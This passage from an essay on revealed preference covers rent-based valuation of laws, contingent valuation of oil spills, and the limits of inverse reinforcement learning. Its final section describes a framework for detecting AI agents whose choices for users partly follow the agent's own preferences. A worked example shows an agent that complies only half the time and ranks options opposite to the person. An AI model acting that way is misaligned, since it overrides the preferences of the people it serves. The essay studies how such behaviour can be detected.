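Moving does even less for someone whose main concern is how a law affects other people. An opponent of abortion who stays in Texas doesn't prevent any abortions in Illinois, and a supporter of abortion access who leaves Texas doesn't help the women who remain. These concerns are closer to judgements about public policy than to preferences about where to live, and rents mostly don't reflect them.

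### When every state has the same law

A law's effect on rents also depends on how many states have it. Malani's argument is easiest to follow with made-up numbers. Imagine a country with ten states of equal size, where moving is free and some states adopt a law against noise at night. The keenest household would pay $800 a month to live under the law. The amount falls steadily from one household to the next, until the last would pay $200 to avoid it. The households that want the law most move to the states that have it, so the extra rent there is

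$800 − $100 × number of states with the law.

| States with the law | Extra rent there | Average value to households living under the law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $700 | $750 |
| 4 | $400 | $600 |
| 8 | $0 | $400 |
| 9 | −$100 | $350 |
| 10 | No comparison possible | $300 |

The first state to adopt the law fills with the tenth of households that value it most, and the least keen of them would pay an extra $700 a month to live there. Once eight states have the law, there are enough homes for everyone who likes it, so nobody has to outbid anyone else and the extra rent disappears. The keenest household still values the law at $800 a month. When a ninth state adopts it, some tenants there would rather live without the law, and landlords have to lower rents to keep them. When all ten states have the law, there is no state without it to compare rents with, although the average household would still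 pay $300 a month to keep it.

Malani estimated a line like this for the diabetes mandates by measuring the extra rent at different numbers of adopting states. The extra rent started at about $26 a month and fell by $1.10 with each average-sized state that joined, reaching zero after 23 or 24 states. The area under the line, multiplied by the roughly 2 million homes in an average state, comes to about $600 million a month. That would be the law's total value to the people who wanted it, if they had all moved to states that had it, even though tenants and owners might have seemed indifferent to the law once the extra rent reached zero.

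For two of the employment laws, the pattern was reversed. Rents fell most when few states had the law, and less as more states adopted it. Malani suggested that employers may have had fewer places to move to escape the law as it spread, but didn't test this explanation.

Before 2022, every American state had to allow abortion until a fetus could survive outside the womb. Rent differences between states therefore couldn't reflect how much people valued that right. Economists could study only smaller differences in state law, such as gestational limits. After Dobbs, states differed on the right itself, so a rent gap could appear even if nobody's opinion had changed. The same problem arises when an AI system learns from examples in which a feature never varies.

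The size of the current gap also depends on how many states have a ban. The 13 ban states had about 75 million residents in 2018, or 23 percent of the country, which happens to match the share of people in Redfin's survey who wanted to avoid places with legal abortion. If moving were free and people chose a state only by its abortion law, supporters of bans could fill those states and the rent gap would be close to zero. But people choose for many other reasons, so many residents of ban states oppose the bans, and this incomplete sorting explains part of the gap.

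### Market value and moral weight

Despite these limits, a change in rents can be useful evidence about a right because it comes from people who gave up money or a convenient place to live. It can include benefits that are hard to count, such as feeling safe or respected. A state government that wants to know whether a law is driving away tenants and workers needs this kind of evidence, whatever it thinks of the law. Malani argued that such estimates could also help legislators decide which reforms deserve their limited time, and he meant them to supplement, not replace, studies of crime, health or employment.

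Others would reply that a right's moral weight doesn't depend on what anyone would pay for it. Rights often exist to protect people whom a majority could outbid or outvote. Malani acknowledged that the method counts every preference, including racial prejudice. Suppose a state forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their race, and many prejudiced tenants leave. Rents fall, and the method counts the law as harmful. Few people would conclude that the state should repeal the law.

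People on both sides of the abortion debate can accept this argument. Rents fell in the ban states, but that gives someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life no reason to change his mind. A rise wouldn't have changed the mind of someone who believes that a woman has a right to end a pregnancy, either. Malani advised researchers to be cautious with laws that people support or oppose largely because of preferences the researcher refuses to count, and in the case of abortion, people disagree about which preferences should be left out.

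## Oil spills and values that no purchase reveals

People who care about abortion law or clean air can move to another state or city, and rents change a little if enough of them do, but those who care about a distant coastline rarely have a comparable choice. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of oil. The damage mattered to many Americans who had never seen the Sound and didn't expect to.

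Nonuse value is the value someone puts on a thing they never use or visit. In 1967, when conservation economics was mainly about making natural resources last, the economist John Krutilla argued that some people would give up money to keep a wild place as it is, even if they never went there. Market choices generally don't reveal this kind of value, as Carson explains in *Contingent Valuation* (2012).

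### Two people who buy the same things

A short proof shows why. Let x be everything a person buys, and let z be the condition of a remote coastline, which she can't change. One person's utility is u(x). A second person has the same tastes but also cares about the coastline, so her utility is u(x) + g(z). When the second person compares two baskets, a and b, the difference between them is

[u(a) + g(z)] − [u(b) + g(z)] = u(a) − u(b).

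The coastline term cancels, so the two people make the same purchases at every price and income. An oil spill lowers g(z) by the same amount for every basket, so the second person's shopping stays the same. Random variation in choices doesn't distinguish the two people either, because the exponential choice rule also depends only on differences in value.

Suppose each has $40,000 to spend, and u is ½ ln(food) + ½ ln(everything else). Both will spend $20,000 on food. Now let g(z) be a when the coast is clean and zero when it is oiled. The most the second person would pay to keep it clean, w, satisfies

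ln(40,000 − w) + a = ln(40,000), so w = 40,000 × (1 − e^(−a)).

She would pay $40 if a is 0.001 and about $3,800 if a is 0.1. Her grocery bills are the same in both cases, and they match those of the person who would pay nothing. We can distinguish these people only with other evidence, such as a survey, a vote or, for an AI system, written principles.

### What fishing trips reveal about a lake

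Economists can infer more about a public good's value when it goes together with something people buy. In 1974 Karl-Göran Mäler set out the necessary condition, now called weak complementarity. It holds if a person who stops buying the related good also stops caring about the public one.

Suppose an angler spends $20 on each trip to a polluted lake and goes 10 times a year. She would take one fewer trip for every $5 increase in the cost per trip, so she would stop going at $70. Her surplus, the amount she would have paid beyond what she did pay, is ½ × 10 × $50 = $250. After a clean-up she goes 16 times a year and would stop only at $100, so her surplus rises to ½ × 16 × $80 = $640. The clean-up therefore seems to be worth $390 a year to her.

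This calculation assumes weak complementarity, which here means that if a trip cost $100, too much for her to visit even the clean lake, she wouldn't care whether the lake was clean. If she would also pay $100 a year just to know that it was clean, the clean-up is worth $490, even though she takes exactly the same trips.

*A Revealed Preference Feasibility Condition for Weak Complementarity* shows that behaviour can sometimes rule out weak complementarity but can never confirm it. *What's the Use?* adds that even ordinary estimates of use value rest on an untestable assumption about preferences. *Can Weak Substitution be Rehabilitated?* considers another assumption economists have tried, that someone with enough of a private substitute gains nothing from further improvements in the public good. For example, a household with a good filter might not care about cleaner river water. But this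 assumption also excludes people who care about the river for its own sake.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

An estimate based on visits to Prince William Sound would have left out almost all of the loss from the spill. Carson cites a study that put the loss from cancelled recreation at $4 million, or about four cents per American household. A federal court had accepted lost nonuse value as grounds for compensation in 1989. Alaska expected to claim for that loss as well, so it paid for a survey.

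The economists used contingent valuation, a method in which interviewers describe a change in a public good and ask what people would pay for it. The answers are contingent on the scenario described. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) reports that the team spent 18 months preparing the questions, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys. Interviewers then questioned 1,043 people across the country in their homes, with a response rate of 75.2 percent.

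Interviewers spent almost half of each 40-minute interview explaining the spill and a plan to prevent another. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax. Interviewers asked whether the person would vote for the plan if the household tax were $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random. They then asked about a second amount, higher for people who had said yes and lower for everyone else. Support for the plan at the first amount was 67 percent at $10, 52 percent at $30, 51 percent at $60 and 34 percent at $120.

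Whenever they had a choice, the economists picked the option that would lower the estimate. They showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. Interviewers told people that the spill hadn't threatened any bird species with extinction and read out respectable reasons for voting against the plan.

The median household would pay about $30, which gives $2.8 billion when multiplied by roughly 91 million English-speaking households. But a total should be calculated from the mean, which is higher because some people would pay a lot. A cautious estimate of the mean, $53.60, gives a total of $4.87 billion, and a curve fitted to the answers gives $7.19 billion.

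Few of the answers were extravagant, with only 17 people accepting a tax of more than 1 percent of their income. People who doubted that the ships would work were much less willing to pay. Another organisation repeated the survey two years later and got almost identical results. Exxon eventually settled for $1 billion in damages, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration.

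### The Deepwater Horizon survey

In 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon well spilled about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes the result of the survey that followed. Interviewers spoke to 3,656 adults in 2013 and 2014, with a response rate of 48 percent. They again asked for a vote on a one-time tax to prevent a similar spill.

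This time the economists varied the harm they described as well as the tax. Some people heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

| One-time tax | Votes for preventing the smaller harm | Votes for preventing the larger harm |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
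| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell as the tax rose, and it was higher for the larger harm at every tax level. The economists estimated that the average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller harm and $153 to prevent the larger one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gives the $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the negotiations were confidential, so the survey's influence on that sum is unknown.

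One vote shows only whether a person's value is above or below a single amount. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*, call this a minimal amount of information. A cautious way to turn such votes into an average is to credit people with the highest listed tax they would accept and nothing more. For the larger harm that gives

$15 × 0.089 + $65 × 0.108 + $135 × 0.034 + $265 × 0.065 + $435 × 0.281 = $152,

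which is very close to the published figure. The last term alone is $122. About four-fifths of the total therefore comes from the 28 percent of people who said yes to $435. If many of them wouldn't really have paid that much, $17.2 billion is far too high.

### Real and imaginary payments

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. Diamond and Hausman (1994) concluded in *Contingent Valuation* that contingent valuation surveys were unfit for assessing damages or for weighing costs against benefits. After 18 more years of research, Hausman (2012) argued in *Contingent Valuation* that people often make up their answers on the spot, and that such surveys "should have zero weight in public decision-making" until the method's old problems are solved.

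In the early 1990s the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing oil-spill damage, and it asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether it could rely on such surveys. In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993), the panel reviewed several comparisons of survey answers with real payments. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when given the chance. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether it would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers with rare fish, and asked another group for the money. More people promised money than gave it, although the average amount promised was about the same as the average gift.

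Carson objects that promises to charities are a poor test. Someone who wants the rivers protected has good reason to promise money so that the charity will start a campaign, and then to let others pay for it. A vote on a compulsory tax removes this incentive. If the tax is $60, I gain by voting yes when the escort ships are worth $80 to me and by voting no when they are worth $40. Economists call such a question consequential if people care about the outcome, believe their answers might affect the decision, and believe they would have to pay. In the Gulf survey, the Department of Commerce, NOAA's parent department, told each household by letter that the study mattered for policy.

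Carson also cites an analysis of laboratory studies in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. Dividing the Exxon Valdez figure by 1.35 would still leave $2.1 billion. People would have to have overstated what they would pay by a factor of about 700 for the true figure to be as low as the $4 million for lost recreation.

For goods that people also use, such as fishing sites, economists can compare surveys with behaviour. Carson and others collected 616 such comparisons and found that survey values averaged 89 percent of the values inferred from behaviour. Carson acknowledges that published studies tend to report either close agreement or very large gaps, which suggests that the results partly reflect what economists expected to find. A more basic difficulty is that these comparisons are possible only where a value affects what people do. People asked about a coast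 they have never seen also lack the familiarity that may have helped people answer questions about hypothetical jobs.

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects*, argues that studies which find no significant gap between real and hypothetical stakes usually don't measure the bias that matters in modern experiments. The average response can be the same with both kinds of stakes even if people would react differently to a change in conditions when real money is involved. By the same reasoning, a survey could give the right average payment but the wrong estimate of how much more people would pay to prevent a larger spill.

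### From 2,000 birds to 200,000

The most damaging evidence against contingent valuation is that people sometimes offer the same amount regardless of how much harm it would prevent. In a study by William Desvousges and colleagues, shoppers said they would pay about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from oil-filled ponds. Arrow and colleagues found such responses hard to reconcile with rational choice.

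Critics proposed that the shoppers were buying a "warm glow", the pleasure of supporting a good cause, which a small donation can provide as well as a large one. Carson replies that the shoppers also heard what share of the population would die: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". To someone who cares about the survival of the population, these could look like the same small loss. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the birds, people offered significantly more to save the larger share.

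The NOAA panel said it would judge a survey unreliable if the answers hardly changed with the scale of the damage. The Exxon Valdez survey did not test this by telling different groups about different amounts of harm. People who expected worse damage were willing to pay more, but that may be because they were more worried about the environment. Later surveys did run the test, and in two large ones, about chemical deposits off Los Angeles and a conservation area in Australia, the groups told about greater harm offered almost twice as much.

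The Gulf survey passed less clearly. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about $9 for the $17 difference between $136 and $153, so that difference alone is only borderline significant. The economists' formal tests used the votes themselves and did find that people responded to the size of the harm.

Diamond and Hausman wanted a stricter check, called an adding-up test. What people would pay for A, plus what they would pay for B once they had A, should equal what they would pay for both. In the Gulf, people who had already bought protection for the marshes and birds for $136 should be willing to pay $17 more to protect the dolphins, corals, fish and turtles as well. If a separate group in that position offered $100, the answers would be inconsistent.

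In 1994 Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed an adding-up test. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran a new one in 2015, and the survey failed. Whitehead questioned their data and how they ran the survey, and in 2020 they replied with a list of 12 mistakes in his critique. Carson argues that the test is impractical because people must imagine having already received and paid for the first good. He also points to an experiment in which students failed the test when the goods were coffee and pizza. That suggests the problem isn't confined to surveys, but it doesn't make an inconsistent estimate of damages more accurate.

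The NOAA panel reached a more modest conclusion than either side. It expected people answering hypothetical questions to overstate what they would pay, but concluded that a careful survey could be the "starting point" for a court's assessment of damages. That still seems about right, because the surveys are good evidence that Americans would have paid far more than four cents a household to protect the Sound, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure in the billions.

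### Consumers and citizens

Both sides of this dispute mostly assume that people have an amount in mind, and disagree about whether a survey can find it. The philosopher Mark Sagoff rejected that assumption. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the valley as it was, and many would have enjoyed the resort. Yet nearly all thought building it would be wrong.

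An economist who studied the students' holidays would find a strong demand for skiing and almost none for wilderness. Sagoff thought the students could, without being confused, consider what they would enjoy as consumers and what their country ought to do as citizens. In his view, a citizen's judgement needs reasons that others can examine, and asking what someone would pay for it is a mistake, like settling a trial by asking what each juror would pay for a conviction.

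Some answers in the Exxon Valdez survey fit this account. About 18 percent of respondents said, before interviewers asked for their reasons, that Exxon or the oil companies should bear the whole cost. They were much less willing to pay than otherwise similar people. Carson and colleagues thought these protests hid how much people valued the Sound, and calculated that without them median willingness to pay would rise from $30 to $37. For Sagoff, though, a view about who ought to pay is part of what a citizen has to say.

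A government still has to decide how much to spend on escort ships. Carson points out that omitting the Sound's nonuse value from the calculation amounts to setting it at zero. A vote on a plan with a stated tax partly answers both men, because people can consider what is right and what it costs at the same time. The result also depends on how economists add up the votes. The median of $30 is roughly the highest tax that a majority would approve, and it counts each person equally. The mean can give richer people more influence, as rents do, because it counts dollars. Using the mean instead of the median accounts for much of the difference between $2.8 billion and $7.19 billion in the Exxon Valdez survey.

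The economist Amartya Sen identified a related problem in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, which distinguishes sympathy from commitment. In Sen's terms, you feel sympathy if news of torture makes you miserable, which gives you a selfish reason to want it stopped. Commitment is when the news doesn't make you worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are prepared to do something about it. A committed person may knowingly choose an option that leaves her worse off than another available one.

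An economist can observe a choice made out of commitment and still misread it. Suppose a driver spends an extra $3 a week to avoid Exxon's petrol stations. He doesn't enjoy the longer drive or expect it to help any seabirds. The $3 shows that he is willing to make a sacrifice, but it doesn't measure how much better off he would be if the coast were clean.

Commitment might also explain some of the answers about birds. A person who thinks companies shouldn't leave open ponds of oil where birds land could reasonably offer the same $80 however many birds die, because she is paying to uphold a rule. Her answer would be sincere and consistent, but an economist still couldn't use it to price each bird.

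### Donations and votes

Real donations and votes avoid one weakness of surveys because people act instead of saying what they would do. A donation can also protect the coast a little, so z is no longer fixed and g(z) can affect the choice.

The effect is usually far too small to measure the value. Suppose two million households each value a protected coast at $30 a year, and protecting it costs $30 million. Together they value it at $60 million, so the protection is worth buying. But one household's $30 pays for only a millionth of the protection, which that household values at a few thousandths of a cent. If its members care only about the result for themselves, they will give nothing and hope that others pay. People give to conservation charities, but their gifts probably reflect warm glow and commitment as much as the value of what the money protects. Total donations could therefore be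 much lower than nonuse value, though for some popular animals they might be higher.

A referendum on a tax deals with free-riding, since everyone has to pay if the measure passes. Carson reports that in the few American cases where economists asked survey questions worded almost exactly like a real ballot measure, the survey predicted the vote well. When the economists counted undecided respondents as no votes, the survey slightly underestimated support. Most of these measures concerned places that people also used, so they aren't a pure test of nonuse value.

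The match also leaves the warm-glow objection partly unanswered. In a large electorate, one vote almost never decides the result. A voter who would hate to pay $60 can therefore support a conservation tax to express approval, knowing that her vote will almost certainly not determine whether she pays. Real voters and survey respondents could both do this, in which case a survey would predict the ballot accurately even though both results overstated what people would give up. Sagoff might reply that a vote is supposed to express approval.

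Such votes are also scarce, because the United States holds no national referendums and, as Carson notes, state and local ballots on this kind of question are infrequent. Each ballot also measures support at only one price. The Exxon Valdez interviewers tested four different taxes for the same escort ships, which would have required four separate national votes.

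## What inverse reinforcement learning can and cannot recover from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from a person's actions, so it can miss values that don't affect those actions. Similarly, an economist can't tell from two people's shopping which of them cares about a remote coastline, because nothing they buy changes the coast. Theorists have worked out quite precisely which parts of a reward function can be recovered from behaviour. Most of their results assume unlimited data, so collecting more of the same behaviour would not remove the limits they found.

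### A feature that every option shares

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, a and b. She loses one point of reward for each minute of the journey, t, and w points if the route crosses a school playground. Let c be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Under the exponential choice rule, her choice depends only on the difference in value:

v(a) − v(b) = [−t(a) − w × c(a)] − [−t(b) − w × c(b)] = t(b) − t(a) − w × [c(a) − c(b)].

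If neither road crosses a playground, the last bracket is zero, so w has no effect on the choice. With β set to 1, a road that takes 10 minutes is chosen over one that takes 12 on 88 percent of journeys, whether w is 0 or 1,000.

The missing weight matters when a new option appears. If a seven-minute shortcut opened across a playground, an observer who had set w to zero would expect the driver to take it about 95 percent of the time.

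A feature can also cancel over a long series of actions. Rolland and colleagues studied variables that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather or the stock market. If someone loves sunshine but can't make it more likely, her love of it adds the same amount to the value of every action. They proved that when such variables exist, no number of experts is enough to recover the full reward function, even if they live in different climates. The mathematics suggests that this is essentially the coastline proof with time added, though Rolland and colleagues don't make that comparison.

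### When acting on a value takes effort

Other values do affect choices, but only through actions that cost something. Suppose recycling a bottle is worth 5 points to a woman, and the walk to the recycling point costs her 4. With β at 1, she recycles 73 percent of the time. An observer who overlooks the walk will infer that recycling is worth only 1 point to her. In general, if each unit of a good thing is worth w, and an action gains d units at a cost of k,

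inferred weight = w − k ÷ d.

If the walk subtracted 6 points, she would recycle only 27 percent of the time, and the observer would conclude that she disliked recycling. The same kind of subtraction is why clean air worth $900 made only a $300 difference in rent.

More varied behaviour can solve this problem. If she is carrying two bottles, recycling them gains her 10 points and the walk still takes away 4, so she almost always goes. Under the choice rule, the logarithm of the odds that she recycles equals the net gain, which is 1 with one bottle and 6 with two. The difference of 5 is the true value of a bottle. An observer can therefore separate the value of a bottle from the penalty for walking by watching her with different loads, provided the penalty is the same each time.

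### Wanting something and being bad at getting it

The observer in these examples knows how people turn values into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who has to learn that from behaviour too. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes the person's biases. The observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation and looks for a planner and reward function that together produce this behaviour.

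Too many pairs of planner and reward function fit the same behaviour to identify the reward from behaviour alone. Suppose a man eats a slice of cake every afternoon. He may like cake and be good at getting it, or he may want to avoid cake and always fail. He may also want nothing and eat from habit. Every possible reward function fits what he does, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the same behaviour.

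Scientists often deal with a surplus of explanations by choosing the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour with a little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a little extra code also turns a description of the behaviour into any of these useless pairs:

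- a planner that always produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does
- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does.

These pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible pair gives another pair that fits equally well and is about as simple. So we can't reliably tell whether the man likes cake by choosing the simplest pair.

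The argument is less conclusive than the title suggests. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the useless ones. They argue that it must include detailed information about people's biases, such as the fact that an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Without this conjecture, the sensible pair might be as simple as any other, but its mirror image would still be about as simple.

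How close the mirror image comes to the original explanation in starting probability depends on how much extra code it needs. A standard way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's starting probability for every additional bit. If reversing two signs took 20 bits, the mirror image would start out about a million times less likely. The proofs don't account for differences of this kind. Still, a 20-bit difference in code length has no obvious bearing on whether a man likes cake.

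The theorem also applies only to an observer who assumes nothing about how rational people are. People often agree when they guess what someone else wants, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Economists make one when they treat a purchase as a sign that the buyer wanted the product. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a reasonable approximation in many cases, but point out that people who fail to reach a goal did not necessarily want to fail. Surveys need such an assumption too, because an answer is also behaviour, and it is evidence of what someone wants only if people usually mean what they say.

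Information about how a person reached a decision can also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to match his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same bet, but an observer who knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob could tell them apart.

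### What stays uncertain when the model is right

Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming that people choose in a particular way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions an observer still can't tell apart under the three most common assumptions. The table summarises their results for an observer who wants to rank all the ways a person could behave, from best to worst, in the same environment where the observer watched them.

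| How the observer assumes people choose | What remains uncertain about the ranking | Errors in the assumption that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| They always take the best action | Usually how the worse options compare | None |
| They follow the exponential rule | Nothing | A wrong β |
| They maximise reward but also like variety | Nothing | A wrong weight on variety |

An observer learns more from people who make mistakes. Suppose a woman always takes the road round a muddy field, although it takes four minutes longer. If each extra minute lowers her reward by one point, her choice shows only that mud lowers it by at least four. If she instead follows the exponential rule, with β at 1, and crosses the field on 12 percent of mornings, the road must be two points better than the field, so mud lowers her reward by six.

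This result holds only while the environment stays the same. Suppose a woman can stay at home, which is worth nothing to her, or walk in a park where she meets a dog half the time. If she loves dogs, a walk might be worth 10 points with a dog and −8 without one. If she hates them, it might be worth −8 with a dog and 10 without. A walk is worth 1 point on average in both cases, so she goes to the park equally often. If she later meets dogs on 60 percent of walks, the average rises to 2.8 for a dog lover and falls to −0.8 for a dog hater. An observer who had wrongly inferred that she loves dogs would now send her out when she wanted to stay in.

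Skalse and Abate proved that for any change in how actions lead to outcomes, however small, some pair of reward functions has this problem. They measured the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how badly someone with one of them could do by following the other. Two functions that predict the same behaviour in the old environment can differ by 1, the maximum, in the new one. But when the change is tiny, the rewards in such a pair have to be extreme. If the chance of meeting a dog rose only from 50 to 51 percent, the two women would come to differ about going out only if a dog made a difference of more than about 100 points to them. The theorem rules out a guarantee against errors this large, but it doesn't show that they are common.

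### Small errors about time and the world

An observer can also be wrong about how people choose. A wrong β does little harm because it scales every reward by the same factor. An overlooked inconvenience, such as the walk to the recycling point, lowers the value of only some actions, so it can change the ranking. An observer who only wants to find the best behaviour can use a weaker assumption, that in every situation people take the best action more often than any other.

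Errors about time discounting are more serious. IRL methods usually assume that people discount future rewards by a fixed factor at each step. Suppose someone gains 900 points on entering her kitchen and loses 1,000 one step later on leaving it. If her discount factor is 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 and cancels the gain, so these rewards have no effect on what she does. If the factor is 0.91, the loss counts as 910 and every visit is a net loss of 10 points.

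Skalse and Abate proved that, for this reason, an observer who is slightly wrong about the discount factor, or about what each action leads to, can infer a reward function about 0.5 or more away from the true one on their scale. These are worst cases, and few people have kitchens like this one.

Slightly inaccurate records of behaviour can also cause large errors in the inferred preferences, but the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. If someone chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time and the observer records 49.9 percent, the inferred preference is backwards, though the mistake would hardly bother her.

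Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 experimental study by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, which found that a wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

### The unused gym membership

A fixed discount factor may be the wrong assumption. Psychologists and economists have often found that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of about 1 ÷ (1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts like this can change her mind simply because time has passed.

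Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Joining costs 1 point, exercising costs 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. With k at 1, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1

before she joins, so it beats going home, which is worth nothing. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

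Her choice depends on how she handles this conflict. If she sticks to her original plan, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee the change, she joins and then goes home. If she foresees it but can't prevent it, she never joins. An observer who assumed a fixed discount factor and saw her join and then go home would have to conclude that she enjoyed paying for the membership.

An observer with the correct model of her behaviour may still want to know what she would do if she weighed the future consistently, perhaps to help her keep to her plans. Skalse and Abate proved that her behaviour usually can't settle this, even with unlimited data. In almost any environment where every task eventually ends, some other reward function predicts exactly the same behaviour but implies a different consistent plan. Her visits to the gym are therefore poor evidence of how much she values her health.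 The theorem's only exception is when the consistent plan discounts the first step exactly as she does.

### Varied environments and chosen experiments

Several of these problems become easier if the observer sees people in more than one environment. Suppose another woman has the same tastes as the woman in the park but lives where she meets a dog on 60 percent of walks. With β at 1, she goes out 94 percent of the time if both women love dogs and 31 percent of the time if both hate them.

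Rolland and colleagues turned this idea into a condition an observer can check. One expert's behaviour leaves one unknown number for each situation. A second expert adds the same number of unknowns, but also adds equations, because both experts must have the same reward function. If the equations leave only one unknown, the observer can recover the reward function except for a constant added to every reward, which never affects behaviour. The condition held in all 100 random environments they tried, each with 18 situations and five actions. In some environments, two experts who differ only in their discount factors are enough to meet the condition.

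The condition failed in a model of a firm that invests while its productivity rises and falls for reasons outside its control. Rolland and colleagues could still recover the reward function exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of the firm's sales, existing capital and new investment, which was true in their model. With real people, the observer would have to list in advance everything those people care about, and anything missing from the list would get no weight.

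An observer can sometimes predict behaviour in a new environment without being able to recover the reward function. In a simulated grid with changing wind, observing four experts was enough to work out the best behaviour under any other pattern of wind, so an observer could help someone cope with the wind without knowing whether they enjoy it.

The requirement that the experts share a reward function is harder to meet outside a simulation. People who love dogs may move to places with more of them, just as people who mind hazardous waste tend to live away from it. Watching the same person before and after a change avoids most of this problem, as long as the change doesn't also alter what they want.

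The observer can learn even faster by choosing the situations. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the observer offers a person a known bonus or penalty for staying in a situation rather than leaving for a standard alternative. If she stays, the next offer is worse, and if she leaves, it is better. Each choice halves the range of possible rewards. If the reward lies between −1 and 1, ten rounds are enough to estimate it to within a thousandth.

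The interviewers in the *Exxon Valdez* survey did something similar with their second tax question. But the choice they described was imaginary, because nobody could let each household decide whether oil would reach Prince William Sound. The guarantee that Amin and colleagues proved requires a learner that can set up any situation and a person who always makes the best choice.

They also considered a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes what to do, and the person corrects it only when the proposal is clearly worse than what she would have done. The learner may never discover the whole reward function, but the number of corrections it needs is limited, and the limit grows roughly with the square of the number of features. A learner that was never given a task involving a route across a playground could perform well for years without knowing how much the driver minded such routes.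 Its first mistake about a playground would count as one correction, however serious it was.

An observer can also try to learn people's biases. One approach is to watch them on tasks where their goal is known, such as a game that pays for points, and use their mistakes to interpret what they do elsewhere. Another is to start with a model of a nearly rational person and adjust it to fit the behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues tested both approaches in 2019 and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to these methods, because both rely on normative assumptions, though fairly modest ones. The first assumes that people make similar mistakes in different tasks, and the second assumes that they are nearly rational.

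For values that do affect choices, behaviour can be more informative than a written description. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared giving an AI system written instructions with giving it examples of a person's choices. As few as two choices predicted the person's preferences as well as the instructions did, largely because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. People often picked the less accurate method when asked which to use. The study did not test either method on a value like concern for a remote coastline, where examples of choices would be no use.

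### When an AI agent does the choosing

People increasingly let AI agents choose products and services for them. The record of those choices may then reflect the agent's preferences as well as the person's. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models the mixture as

agent's choices = α × person's choices + (1 − α) × choices the agent would make alone.

Here α is the agent's compliance, the probability that it follows the person's preferences instead of its own. Both sets of preferences follow the exponential rule. Under that rule, removing option C from a menu doesn't change how often someone picks A relative to B. A mixture of two different sets of preferences usually breaks this pattern. The table shows one of Suleymanov's examples.

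| Who chooses | A, B and C available | Only A and B available |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 3/5, 2/5 |
| Agent on the person's behalf | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7/15, 8/15 |
| Agent alone (inferred) | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |

The person picks A and B in the ratio 3 to 2 from both menus. The agent picks them equally often from the full menu but picks B more often than A when C is missing, so it can't be following a single set of preferences. Suleymanov calculates from the size of this shift that α is one-half. Subtracting the person's half of the mixture gives the last row, where the agent's own ranking is the reverse of the person's.

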